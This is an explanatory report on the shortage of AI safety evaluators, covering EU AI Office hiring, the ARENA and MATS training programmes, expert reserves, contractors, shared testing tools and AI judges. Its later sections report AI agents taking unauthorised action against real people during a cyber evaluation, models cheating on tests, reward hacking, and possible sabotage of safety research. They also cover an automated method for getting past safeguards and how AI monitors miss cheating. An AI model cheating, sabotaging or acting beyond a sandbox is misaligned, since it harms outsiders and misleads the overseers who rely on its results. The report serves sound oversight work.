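1. Meet the entry conditions. Candidates must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly, and know a second well enough to do the job.
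2. Fill in the office's own form by 8 September 2026, and also register in the central recruitment database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office.
3. Wait for a vacancy. Each time a post opens, the office searches the stored forms for the best matches.
4. Sit EPSO's computer-based multiple-choice test, if invited. Anyone who hasn't already passed it must do so before the Commission can hire them.
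5. Attend an interview. Doing well doesn't guarantee an offer.
6. Sign a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years in total.

The Commission can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and on its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

The wait is probably the biggest problem for someone with other offers. An engineer who applied on the last day could wait about four months, until the beginning of 2027, or about 15 months, until the end of that year. Keeping applications on file does save time once a post opens, because the office doesn't have to advertise it again. But Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while the office processed their applications.

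The multiple-choice test adds another step to hiring and is a poor way to tell whether a candidate could build a secure sandbox or spot a broken scoring program. The office has to assess those skills at the interview.

People with permanent jobs may be reluctant to leave them for a one-year contract. Jimmy Farrell, an EU policy specialist at the organisation Pour Demain, argues that the Commission must offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay, according to tportal. If the 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 are on the same terms, the six-year limit means that those who remain will have to leave or find another kind of contract from about 2030. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor before joining the Commission in early 2025, has already left the safety unit.

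Salaries at the office are far below those at AI companies. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave little flexibility to attract people from the private sector.

### Are there enough Europeans to hire?

Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer in 2025 that "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small", but Interface's data suggest it is larger. Its *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) counts more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers working in Germany alone, based on online professional profiles from September 2025. Filling forty posts would take fewer than one in 400 of them. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (2025), by Interface and CEPS, cites earlier research in which the EU had more AI experts per head than the United States or Britain, although many left for America. By late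 2025, however, more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way.

These figures cover a much broader group than evaluators, including anyone who works with deep learning or other advanced AI methods, such as an engineer who builds image recognition for a car factory. The sorting is also rough. In the 2025 study, a language model assigned people to skill levels from their profiles, and it agreed with human reviewers on 80 of 100 test cases. Pal may well be right about people who can test frontier models, but the evidence that Europe has few AI engineers in general is weak.

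The citizenship rule excludes many people who already live in the EU. Only 49.8% of Germany's AI workers took their first degree in Germany, according to interface. Some of the rest come from other EU countries or have since become EU citizens, so the rule excludes fewer than half of Germany's AI workers. People who took their first degree in India make up 8.3% of the EU's AI workforce and 29.8% of Ireland's, and the AI Office can't hire those without EU citizenship. It also can't hire a British engineer from DeepMind, whereas UK AISI can employ a German in many of its technical roles.

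The language rule probably matters less. A Dutch or Polish engineer who works in English already knows two official EU languages. The rule mainly excludes people who speak only English, most of whom are not EU citizens anyway.

Another difficulty is that all the new posts are in Brussels. Munich, Amsterdam and Berlin are the only EU cities among the 25 with the most AI workers worldwide, according to interface. Pal said that sought-after Europeans tended to move to the United States or choose cities such as London, Paris, Amsterdam or Barcelona.

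The EU AI Office needs people who can test advanced models, hold an EU passport, will move to Brussels for an EU salary and can wait months for a one-year contract. None of these conditions is unusual for an EU job, but even a large pool of engineers may contain few people who meet all of them.

Transformer also reported pressure to balance the staff among the 27 EU nationalities, which it said had slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates. This is informed opinion about how the Commission works, not evidence of a quota. Baneth doubted that there was any "hard-coded requirement" and thought an "implicit political desire" for a diverse staff much more likely. The AI Office's July 2026 call requires EU citizenship but sets no shares for each nationality.

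In a call for its IT department, the European Commission (2026) said that it wanted a "geographically balanced pool of candidates" and encouraged applications from particular member states. Encouraging more people to apply needn't slow hiring, but managers would delay it if they passed over a qualified German because they already had several and kept looking for someone from a smaller country. Published data on the nationality of applicants and recruits would show whether this happens.

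### The two leadership vacancies

The office opened without a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. In June 2024 the Commission expected to announce both appointments that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024). Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, but the Commission has since filled them.

Matthieu Delescluse became head of the AI Office's safety unit in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Until then, Lucilla Sioli, who leads the office, had also run the unit. Delescluse is a long-serving EU official who worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal.

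The adviser's job is closer to evaluation. According to the advert, quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would "particularly focus on the testing and evaluation" of general-purpose models. Applications closed in December 2024. By August 2026, about 20 months later, the post had gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

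Early on, the Commission looked for a lead scientific adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a scientist of the right calibre. They warned that the office would struggle to attract other specialists without a well-qualified leader. UK AISI's experience supports this, since its early senior hires helped it recruit. Abate's appointment gives the AI Office a similar advantage, but he arrived after it had spent two years competing for staff without a scientific leader.

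### More powers for the same staff

Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models and evaluate those models itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can also order companies to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

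The office's new duties also include supervising AI products that companies build on their own models, such as chatbots, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these duties and the office's first formal requests for information, which it dates to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August.

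The AI Office sent one set of requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. Even if the 71 people in the two enforcement units did nothing else, there would be little more than two of them for each company. Lawyers can check many of those answers. But the office also asked developers of advanced models about their security, their monitoring of released models and the independent evaluations they had commissioned. Someone who has never run an evaluation would struggle to tell whether an outside evaluator elicited a model's full ability.

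The Commission also wants to do its own tests. It is building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This work will require infrastructure and security engineers, whom METR has also found hard to hire. More staff would not solve every problem. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

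In December 2024 Voss called for more than 200 staff in the safety and compliance units by the end of 2025. In August 2026 the units had 71, just over a third of that. The 40 posts planned for 2027 would bring them to about 111 if nobody left.

Voss argued partly by comparison. Virkkunen had promised 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Britain's institute already had more than 150 staff without a law to enforce. These comparisons support a fair criticism of the Commission's priorities, but they don't measure the work the AI Act creates. According to Christoph, Pour Demain has proposed a different target of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In October 2026 Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks. Uuk reports that Voss complained the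 same month that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

The Commission says it can do the job. When the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU was technically able to enforce its rules, Virkkunen pointed to the staff of 140, the specialists in the safety unit and support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. She added that access to models would become mandatory in August. The Commission can also call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, appointed in June according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier has called the rules "fully fit for purpose", but he was defending the law, which could be strong and still lack people to enforce it.

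The critics are more convincing about the next year or two, because the Commission itself wants 40 more people for enforcement and they will arrive well after the powers took effect. It is much less clear whether the right number of staff is 111, 160 or 200. That depends on how many models the office intends to test itself and how often it is willing to rely on the companies' own results.

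## How are new evaluators trained, and how long does it take?

UK AISI wants applicants with a track record of relevant work, so aspiring evaluators have to learn the skills elsewhere first. They come from machine-learning research, software or security engineering, or specialist fields such as biology. NIST says its testing centre has staff from all of these backgrounds, along with measurement scientists, who work on making tests valid and reliable.

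New evaluators lack different skills depending on their background. A doctorate in machine learning takes roughly three to six years and teaches people to design experiments, but not to build a secure sandbox. An experienced software engineer can build the sandbox but may never have run a controlled experiment on a model. A virologist can tell which laboratory steps a model got wrong but may be unable to program the test. Short courses and fellowships are meant to teach the missing skills in weeks or months.

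### ARENA and MATS

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week course in London for people who can already program well. According to Scriven's *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026), the May–June 2026 course received 571 applications. Twenty-seven people started, or 4.7% of applicants, and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 held or were studying for doctorates. The report gives no cost per person.

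Only one of the five weeks is about evaluations. Participants work out how a model might cause harm, use a language model to write test questions, build AI agents, and learn Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework. On average, they rated their confidence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 afterwards.

The participants' self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, but their comments are more informative. They thought they could have learned the evaluation material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. Some wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong or weak, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. A good programmer can apparently learn the tools in a week or two, but learning to judge a result like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol takes longer.

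MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is closer to an apprenticeship. Fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London doing research under a mentor, and MATS accepts more than 80% of them for another 6 to 12 months of funded work (*Advance your career in AI alignment & security*). Evaluation is one of many subjects they can choose. Each cohort has about 120 fellows, and in autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, starting with a ten-week one (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*).

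MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Mentors had ranked 189 applicants they would consider, and the 63 who got no offer went onto a waiting list. About a quarter of all applicants had applied to an earlier cohort, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so adding up applications from several cohorts would count many people more than once.

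Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, put the cost of an extra place at $35,000 while raising money for the summer 2025 cohort. The current cost is probably higher, since the stipend of $1,250 a week and computing budget of $2,000 a week come to $39,000 over 12 weeks, before housing, meals and staff. Still, $39,000 is less than two months' pay at the bottom of METR's range for evaluators.

MATS (2026) also checked whether its admissions process picks the right people. Over three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of participants' work. Everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These results partly reflect who was admitted, because a test looks less useful when nobody with a low score gets in. But they support the suspicion that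 strict technical screening turns away some people who would do the job well.

### One cohort from application to job

The summer 2026 ARENA course can be followed from the first application to the last day, but what participants did afterwards has to be estimated. The table marks these estimates, which are based on MATS's figure that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and on the current employers of the 13 alumni profiled on the MATS website. Two of the 13 work at evaluation bodies (UK AISI and Apollo Research) and three work at the AI company Anthropic.

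| Stage | People | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 571 | reported |
| Selected | 35 | reported, though the summary says 30 |
| Started | 27 | reported |
| Finished | 26 | reported |
| Had a full-time AI safety job confirmed by the last day | 6 | reported |
| Will work in AI safety | about 20 | **estimate**: 75% of 26 |
| Of those, at evaluation bodies | about 3 | **estimate**: 2 in 13 |
| Of those, at AI companies | about 5 | **estimate**: 3 in 13 |

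The last two estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because MATS chose those profiles to advertise its programme. ARENA also wasn't responsible for every outcome in the table. All six people with confirmed jobs had their offers before the course began, and eight participants already had AI safety experience. Of six others who were in hiring processes on the last day, two had found the opening by attending. Most of the remaining 14 were applying for jobs or planning to.

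By the same method, a MATS cohort of 120 would send about 14 people to evaluation bodies and 21 to AI companies. Three such cohorts a year would produce about 42 evaluators outside the companies. UK AISI's technical team has recently grown by about one person a month, and METR's whole staff by about five in a year. Unless departures open up many posts, there may soon be more trained juniors than jobs for them.

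Finding work can also take time. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 61% of fellows in one extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had no job by December 2024. MATS has separately claimed that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in the field. The figure for all alumni is 75%, possibly because it includes more people who are still looking.

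### Do the programmes mainly supply AI companies?

AI companies pay more than most evaluation bodies, so donors to these programmes could end up paying to train the companies' staff. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among the employers that have hired its alumni.

MATS's older data give this objection only limited support. In 2024, three alumni described jobs that MATS classed as work on AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at Anthropic (*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*). Most of the fellows in the spring 2024 extension hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had joined one.

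In a late 2025 survey of MATS alumni, the table of outcomes covers 106 people and lists about 95% under "AI safety org" and about 81% under "frontier lab". The two groups must overlap heavily, and the table doesn't separate people who test models from people who make them more capable. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. For these reasons, the survey can't show what share of graduates companies hire.

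Little evidence supports the claim that MATS mostly trains people to build stronger models. Many graduates quite plausibly do safety work inside companies, like the three profiled Anthropic employees. Some of these graduates may well be evaluators, but they don't add to independent testing.

### What limits faster growth?

MATS has grown from an initial five fellows, which shows that training places can multiply in a few years. Money has been one limit on that growth. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes funding and talent as the main bottlenecks in technical AI safety from early 2025. The foundation, a major funder of MATS, increased its grants in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

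At least in winter 2024–25, MATS had enough willing mentors to take more fellows than it planned to. Eighty-seven researchers offered to mentor and asked for 223 fellows between them, but MATS expected to take only 80 (*MATS mentor selection*). MATS has also reduced the number of fellows per mentor, from about three in winter 2023–24 (63 fellows and 20 mentors, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*) to about 1.2 in 2026 (about 120 fellows and 100 mentors).

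But supervising someone for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than supervising them for their first years in a job. The best supervisors are also the people evaluation bodies most need for testing. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, runs Apollo Research, mentors at MATS, and spoke at ARENA twice during the summer 2026 course.

How quickly juniors become supervisors matters as much as how many juniors there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has ten supervisors, each trains two people at a time, half the trainees become supervisors, and no supervisors leave. If it takes two years to become a supervisor, the number of supervisors doubles every two years, growing 41% a year. If it takes four years, the number grows 19% a year.

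Much of the knowledge is also hard to get from outside. Many details of pre-release tests are confidential, and trainees can't practise on models they aren't allowed to use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. Students can learn Inspect by testing public models, but that won't teach them how to conduct an investigation like METR's.

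Computing budgets limit how much trainees can practice on long tests. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for an attempt at "The Last Ones". At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $500. A MATS fellow's weekly budget would pay for four such attempts, while METR usually runs each task six times.

Scriven writes that methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months, so experienced people have to keep rewriting the course material as well as teaching it.

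### From junior researcher to test leader

Someone who took ARENA, then MATS, then a MATS extension would spend 10 to 16 months in training, not counting the gaps between programmes. ARENA's summer course, for example, began 11 weeks after its application deadline. This much training is enough to become a useful junior researcher, but leading a test programme also involves choosing what to test, supervising others and defending the conclusions to a company or a minister.

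Employers seem to find leaders much harder to recruit. More than ten hiring managers at AI safety organisations said their main difficulty was finding people who could "own and lead work independently", according to BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. They accepted either long professional experience or a few impressive projects, and didn't set a fixed number of years. This fits Beth Barnes's description of some METR staff as young but senior in ability.

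A few people make the move quickly. Joseph Bloom was a MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 and by September 2026 was head of Model Transparency at UK AISI, at most two and a half years later. Hobbhahn went from the winter 2022–23 cohort to running Apollo, but he had already done a doctorate in machine learning. Nobody has published an average, and MATS has an incentive to advertise such careers, so two or three years is probably faster than normal.

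Research managers are also scarce. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Kidd says these jobs are hard to fill because they require some knowledge of AI safety research, strong interpersonal skills and management experience. MATS gives each fellow a research manager to help plan the project and remove obstacles, which leaves the mentor more time for scientific advice.

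Fellowships may not be selecting for these abilities. In the MATS groups that worked on capability evaluations, among applicants with similar technical scores, those with higher soft-skills scores were slightly less likely to be selected. The result comes from one cohort and could be noise. If it is real, mentors are choosing the assistants they want for 12 weeks, who may not be the people best suited to lead a team three years later.

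### Retraining experienced engineers and specialists

Hiring mid-career people may be a quicker way to fill senior posts, because many already know how to run a project. For example, one of MATS's research managers spent a decade as a data scientist at Uber, according to Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive is married to her.

Security engineers probably have the least to learn. Nicholas Carlini, who researches attacks on AI models, began as a penetration tester, someone paid to break into computer systems. At a 2024 workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), he said his work on AI models was much more ad hoc than penetration testing, which had standard procedures.

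Speakers at the workshop disagreed about how well security skills transfer. Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, argued that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding flaws in software. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought evaluating AI was more complex, because models behave probabilistically and it is hard to identify the harm or its cause. Ellis's view is more convincing for attacks on a model's safeguards, where one success is enough to show a flaw. Safety evaluations are closer to Chowdhury's description, because the tester has to estimate how often a model misbehaves and whether it can detect that it is being tested.

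ARENA's January–February 2026 course drew heavily on mid-career software engineers, according to the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*, while the summer course had more academics. Confidence in evaluations rose by 3.4 points in the first group and 3.6 in the second. The engineers started with more confidence, but neither group seems to have learned the basics noticeably faster in this rough comparison.

Biologists and other specialists don't need to learn every part of an evaluator's job. A virologist might need only weeks of preparation to write test questions and judge a model's answers if colleagues handle the software and the overall design.

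The main obstacle for experienced people is often leaving their present job. MATS's stipend is worth $65,000 a year, a large pay cut for most senior engineers, and a full-time fellowship may mean months away from family. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which avoids both problems with a 14-week part-time course for people who can't pause their careers. An employer could go further by hiring a good security engineer at full pay and teaching them evaluation on the job. That would probably produce a competent cyber evaluator sooner than any fellowship, but it would take up the time of the same few supervisors.

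## How far can contractors, shared tools and AI systems make up for missing staff?

An evaluation body that can't hire or train enough people can borrow experts, pay a specialist firm, use software another team has built, or give some of the work to AI systems.

### Borrowing experts

Some organisations lend each other staff for a fixed period, which is called a secondment. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and to allow transfers of experts between their institutes, according to UK AISI's blog.

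A loan like this doesn't increase the total number of evaluators. If METR lends a researcher to the EU AI Office for a month, the office gains a month of testing that METR loses. Borrowing makes the most sense for expertise that a team needs only occasionally, such as knowledge of one class of nerve agent, because few testing bodies could keep such a specialist busy all year.

If each of the 60 outside experts on the EU's scientific panel gave one day a month, together they would do about as much work as three full-time employees. The AI Office's contract with METR for technical help is small, according to AI Engineer's *METR*, a profile by a conference organiser. Staff in Brussels still have to choose the questions, share confidential information safely and decide what to do with the advice.

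### An American reserve for emergencies

In November 2025, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI and two other organisations proposed a more ambitious form of borrowing in *Building AI Surge Capacity*. They want the American government to be able to call in outside experts within days or weeks of a national security crisis involving AI. In one of their scenarios, hackers steal a model that is good at designing biological agents and publish it online. The experts would assess how dangerous the model is and help limit its misuse.

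The proposal's main element is a reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and non-profits. The government would vet them and give them security clearances in advance. They would train together regularly and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

O'Brien and colleagues also want more permanent staff, but they give several reasons for not relying on permanent staff alone, of which cost is the simplest. They argue that paying hundreds of specialists competitive salaries would be too expensive, and that federal pay ceilings would probably prevent it anyway. At $500,000 each, roughly the median pay of a software engineer at an AI company, 300 specialists would cost $150 million a year, fifteen times the American testing centre's appropriation for 2026. Paying 300 reservists at the same rate for 20 working days of training a year would cost about $12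 million.

Another reason is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The people who know the latest systems best usually work on them, and most are outside government. A permanent official who left an AI company three years ago may know little about how it trains models today.

Their third argument is that a reserve is more flexible than permanent posts, which fix the mix of skills in advance. A government that has hired ten biologists can't use them to trace a cyberattack. With a reserve of both biologists and cybersecurity experts, it could call up only those it needed.

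The report's summary lists speed as a fourth advantage, but speed depends on preparation. O'Brien and colleagues found that even the faster ways of hiring outsiders routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year.

These arguments are convincing for emergencies but much weaker for routine testing. Companies release models all year round, so a testing body can plan for that work. Someone who comes for a month may also leave soon after learning how the tests run. The paper itself describes crisis response as a fundamentally different task from filling permanent posts.

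A reserve could also interrupt routine testing. The report divides specialists into eight types and lists which would be needed in each of seven possible crises. Only specialists in model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are needed in all seven. In a crisis, the government would therefore call up many of the people who test models for METR or the AI companies, perhaps when their employers needed them most. According to the report, some employers would probably resist.

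**What the law allows now.** American agencies can already borrow people in several ways, which O'Brien and colleagues compare in detail:

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | the agency and the home employer agree on a split | two years, with one extension of up to two more |
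| Expert or consultant | anyone | the agency, up to about $163,000 a year, or nobody | may not do regular employees' work or fill staff shortages |
| "Critical hiring need" appointment | anyone | the agency, on the federal pay scale | 60 days in any 12 months |
| Contract with an outside organisation | the organisation's staff | the agency pays the organisation | new contracts can take a long time to set up |

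The rule on consultants matters most to an understaffed testing centre. The centre could bring in a consultant to advise on an unusual biological test, but not to fill in for missing evaluators on its standard evaluations. People on 60-day appointments can do ordinary work, but filling one position for a year would take six of them in turn.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act works well for borrowing staff from METR and other non-profits, who can keep their normal salaries if their employer continues to pay them. It excludes employees of for-profit AI companies, and it is unreliable in an emergency because the lending organisation can end the assignment at any time. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for such assignments even with plenty of notice.

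An engineer from an AI company could come by one of the other routes as a "special government employee", who may serve no more than 130 days a year. The company could keep paying the engineer, and some ethics rules would be looser. But criminal law would still generally forbid work that would directly and predictably affect the engineer's own finances or the company's. That would make it very hard for the engineer to test the company's newest model, even though few people outside the company would understand it as well.

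Contractors are easier to bring in because federal conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to them in the same way as to federal employees. But this also removes some protection against a tester who owns shares in the company being tested.

Borrowed experts need permanent staff to brief them, give them access to systems and check their work. O'Brien and colleagues put the American testing centre's staff at slightly over 20 in late 2025, although its 2026 funding could have paid for 33. With 50 reservists, the centre would have had more than two for each member of staff.

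### Specialist firms

AI companies hire outside testers for three main purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. Some testers check the company's own evaluations, some test the model with their own methods, and others supply expertise or capacity the company lacks.

Only the last of these directly replaces missing staff. A company with a thousand evaluators would still benefit from having an outsider check its results, because its own staff might share assumptions or have a financial interest in the launch.

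Outside testing also takes up the developer's own staff time. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for automating AI research, and an outside firm reruns the tests. The firm needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum says are often difficult to provide. The developer's engineers have to prepare all this and answer questions when the results differ. The effort can be worthwhile, because reruns often reveal scoring errors or show that a small change in wording alters the result.

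It is less clear who checks the firms. The Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards for capability tests makes results hard to compare. Its members buy these services and have an interest in deciding when to use them, which is a reason for caution about its view that outside assessment should complement companies' internal work, not replace it. Its admission about standards is more credible because it doesn't make the members' own testing look better.

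Without standards, the client has to do most of the checking. UK AISI and Irregular, a firm that tests models' cyber abilities, found that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do. A contractor on a fixed fee would save money by setting a smaller budget, so the client would need someone who knew enough to specify the budget in the contract.

In 2026, misconfigured tests involving Irregular let models reach real companies.

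### Inspect, Hawk and shared tests

Shared software probably saves more work than borrowing or contracting staff, because many teams can use it at once. UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, in 2024. In June 2026 it published an Engineering Playbook, which explains the rest of the system it had spent two years building.

According to UK AISI, the Playbook has five parts. "Evaluate" covers the tests, and "Isolate" covers the sandboxes that contain them. "Connect" manages access to AI companies' models and tracks costs. "Run" gives researchers the machines and data they need, and "Scale" explains how to host the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a supercomputer.

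These tools spare a new team some steps almost entirely, but others hardly at all:

| Part of the work | What a team can reuse | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect | write private tests that models can't have seen in training |
| Building a sandbox | three sandboxing plugins, with guidance on choosing one | judge the danger, set up the sandbox and watch it |
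| Running the model | Inspect for each test, METR's Hawk for running many at once | maintain cloud accounts, access keys and permissions |
| Reading transcripts | Inspect Scout and Transect, which help people find and follow important runs | decide what the model was doing |
| Analysing scores | statistical tools such as optstop | choose the assumptions and explain the result |

Nothing in the table chooses which harm to test for or finds skilled people to provide a human baseline.

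Apollo Research dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes for AI agents. On its page about *Vivaria*, its older system, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects too.

Optstop saves computing time by continuing a test only where the result is still uncertain. A standard formula shows why this helps:

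runs needed ≈ 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the model's success rate and *m* is the margin of error. For a margin of 10 percentage points, a task the model passes half the time needs about 96 runs, but one it passes 95% of the time needs only about 18. The formula is rough for rates close to 0% or 100%. Stopping early saves more computer time than staff time, because someone still has to decide how precise the estimate needs to be.

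METR built Hawk on top of Inspect to **run many tests at once**. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, an evaluator lists the tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination in isolated containers. It also manages access keys, stores the results in a database and can scan transcripts for signs of reward hacking.

Setting up Hawk takes some skill. METR's *Deploying Hawk on AWS* describes a first installation that takes 30 to 45 minutes and creates about 460 resources in Amazon's cloud. New Amazon accounts usually allow too little computing for the standard set-up, and getting permission to use more can take days. The team also has to arrange internet addresses, logins and permission to use each model.

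A good cloud engineer can do all this without knowing much about AI risk. That makes Hawk useful to teams that struggle to hire people to maintain their computing systems, as METR did in 2025. A new team that uses Hawk probably needs fewer of these engineers, but it still needs at least one.

Containment is harder to hand over to a tool. UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit includes simple containers for getting started and much stronger isolation, based on virtual machines, for high-risk tests, but the user still has to choose the right one and set it up correctly. UK AISI had a serious failure in 2026, when AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later described the security changes it had made and said more work remained. Since this happened to the team that wrote the toolkit, a new team shouldn't assume that installing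 it will be enough.

Another drawback of relying on a single framework is that a scoring bug in Inspect could distort the results of every organization that uses it, and they might take their agreement as confirmation that the results are right. METR was able to discover that o3 scored higher under Vivaria than under Inspect only because it had run the model under both. But Inspect has had more than 240 contributors, so someone is more likely to notice a bug in it than in software that one small team doesn't share.

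**Testing institutes can share the work.** In July 2025, an international group of institutes tested AI agents together on fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to work more closely with its Australian counterpart. NIST says the American centre has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person needs six months to build a test and two weeks to run it on each model. Two institutes that each build a test and run it on the same four models spend 16 months of staff time in total. If they build one test together and divide the models between them, they spend eight months, plus coordination time. But they lose a useful check, because two separately built tests that agree are stronger evidence than one.

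### AI systems as evaluators

AI agents can already do much of the programming that testing involves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) studied whether they could do the rest of a researcher's job. The team, which included people from Princeton and UK AISI, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

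The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on either research question, and the authors rejected both results. Another run using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approach to the problem, though having worked on the same question also made them unusually well qualified to judge. The study concerned AI research in general, but designing a new evaluation is similar work. Evaluators have to turn a vague worry about a model into a question they can test, and then notice if their experiment tests something else. The result supports using agents to write code for sandboxes and scoring programs more than letting them design tests, though later models may well do better.

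Automation seems to work best where success is easy to check. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that finds ways past the strongest AI safeguards. Such an attack is fairly easy to check, because the model either answers the forbidden questions or refuses. The institute's engineers have also used frontier models to look for security mistakes in its research platform, and an engineer can confirm each one by looking at the settings.

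Evaluators often use a language model to mark answers or flag suspicious transcripts, which can save a lot of reading. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs, and an AI judge catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest runs. The judge flags 18 real cases and 49 false ones, so people read 67 transcripts instead of 1,000 but miss two cases of cheating.

The judge is much less reliable if nobody reads the flagged runs. Taken at face value, its output suggests that the model cheated in 6.7% of runs, more than three times the true figure. An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

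true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%, which is correct. But if the analyst believes the false-alarm rate is 4% when it is 5%, the answer rises to 3.1%.

A team can only measure the false-alarm rate by comparing the judge's decisions with people's. By the formula for the number of runs, measuring a rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-checked honest transcripts, more than the whole evaluation in the example. The team can reuse these transcripts to test later judges, but a new model may cheat in unfamiliar ways, which could change the judge's error rates. AI judges therefore save the most work on tests that a team repeats often, and the least on a new kind of test or an unusual model. In 2025, UK AISI published a statistical method for measuring a judge's reliability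 while answering the main research question, which should reduce the extra work.

Adding a second AI judge helps less when both judges make the same mistakes. Two judges that each miss 10% of cheating would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but if both came from the same underlying model, they could miss nearly the same 10%. The danger is greatest when a model judges another version of itself, because their shared training may have given both the same flaws.

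A model might also cheat while running a test. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it has studied whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A model that exploits a bug to pass a test could invent a result when asked to run one, and the invented result would be hard to spot if another model wrote the summary. Evaluators can reduce this risk by rerunning a random sample of the tests themselves.

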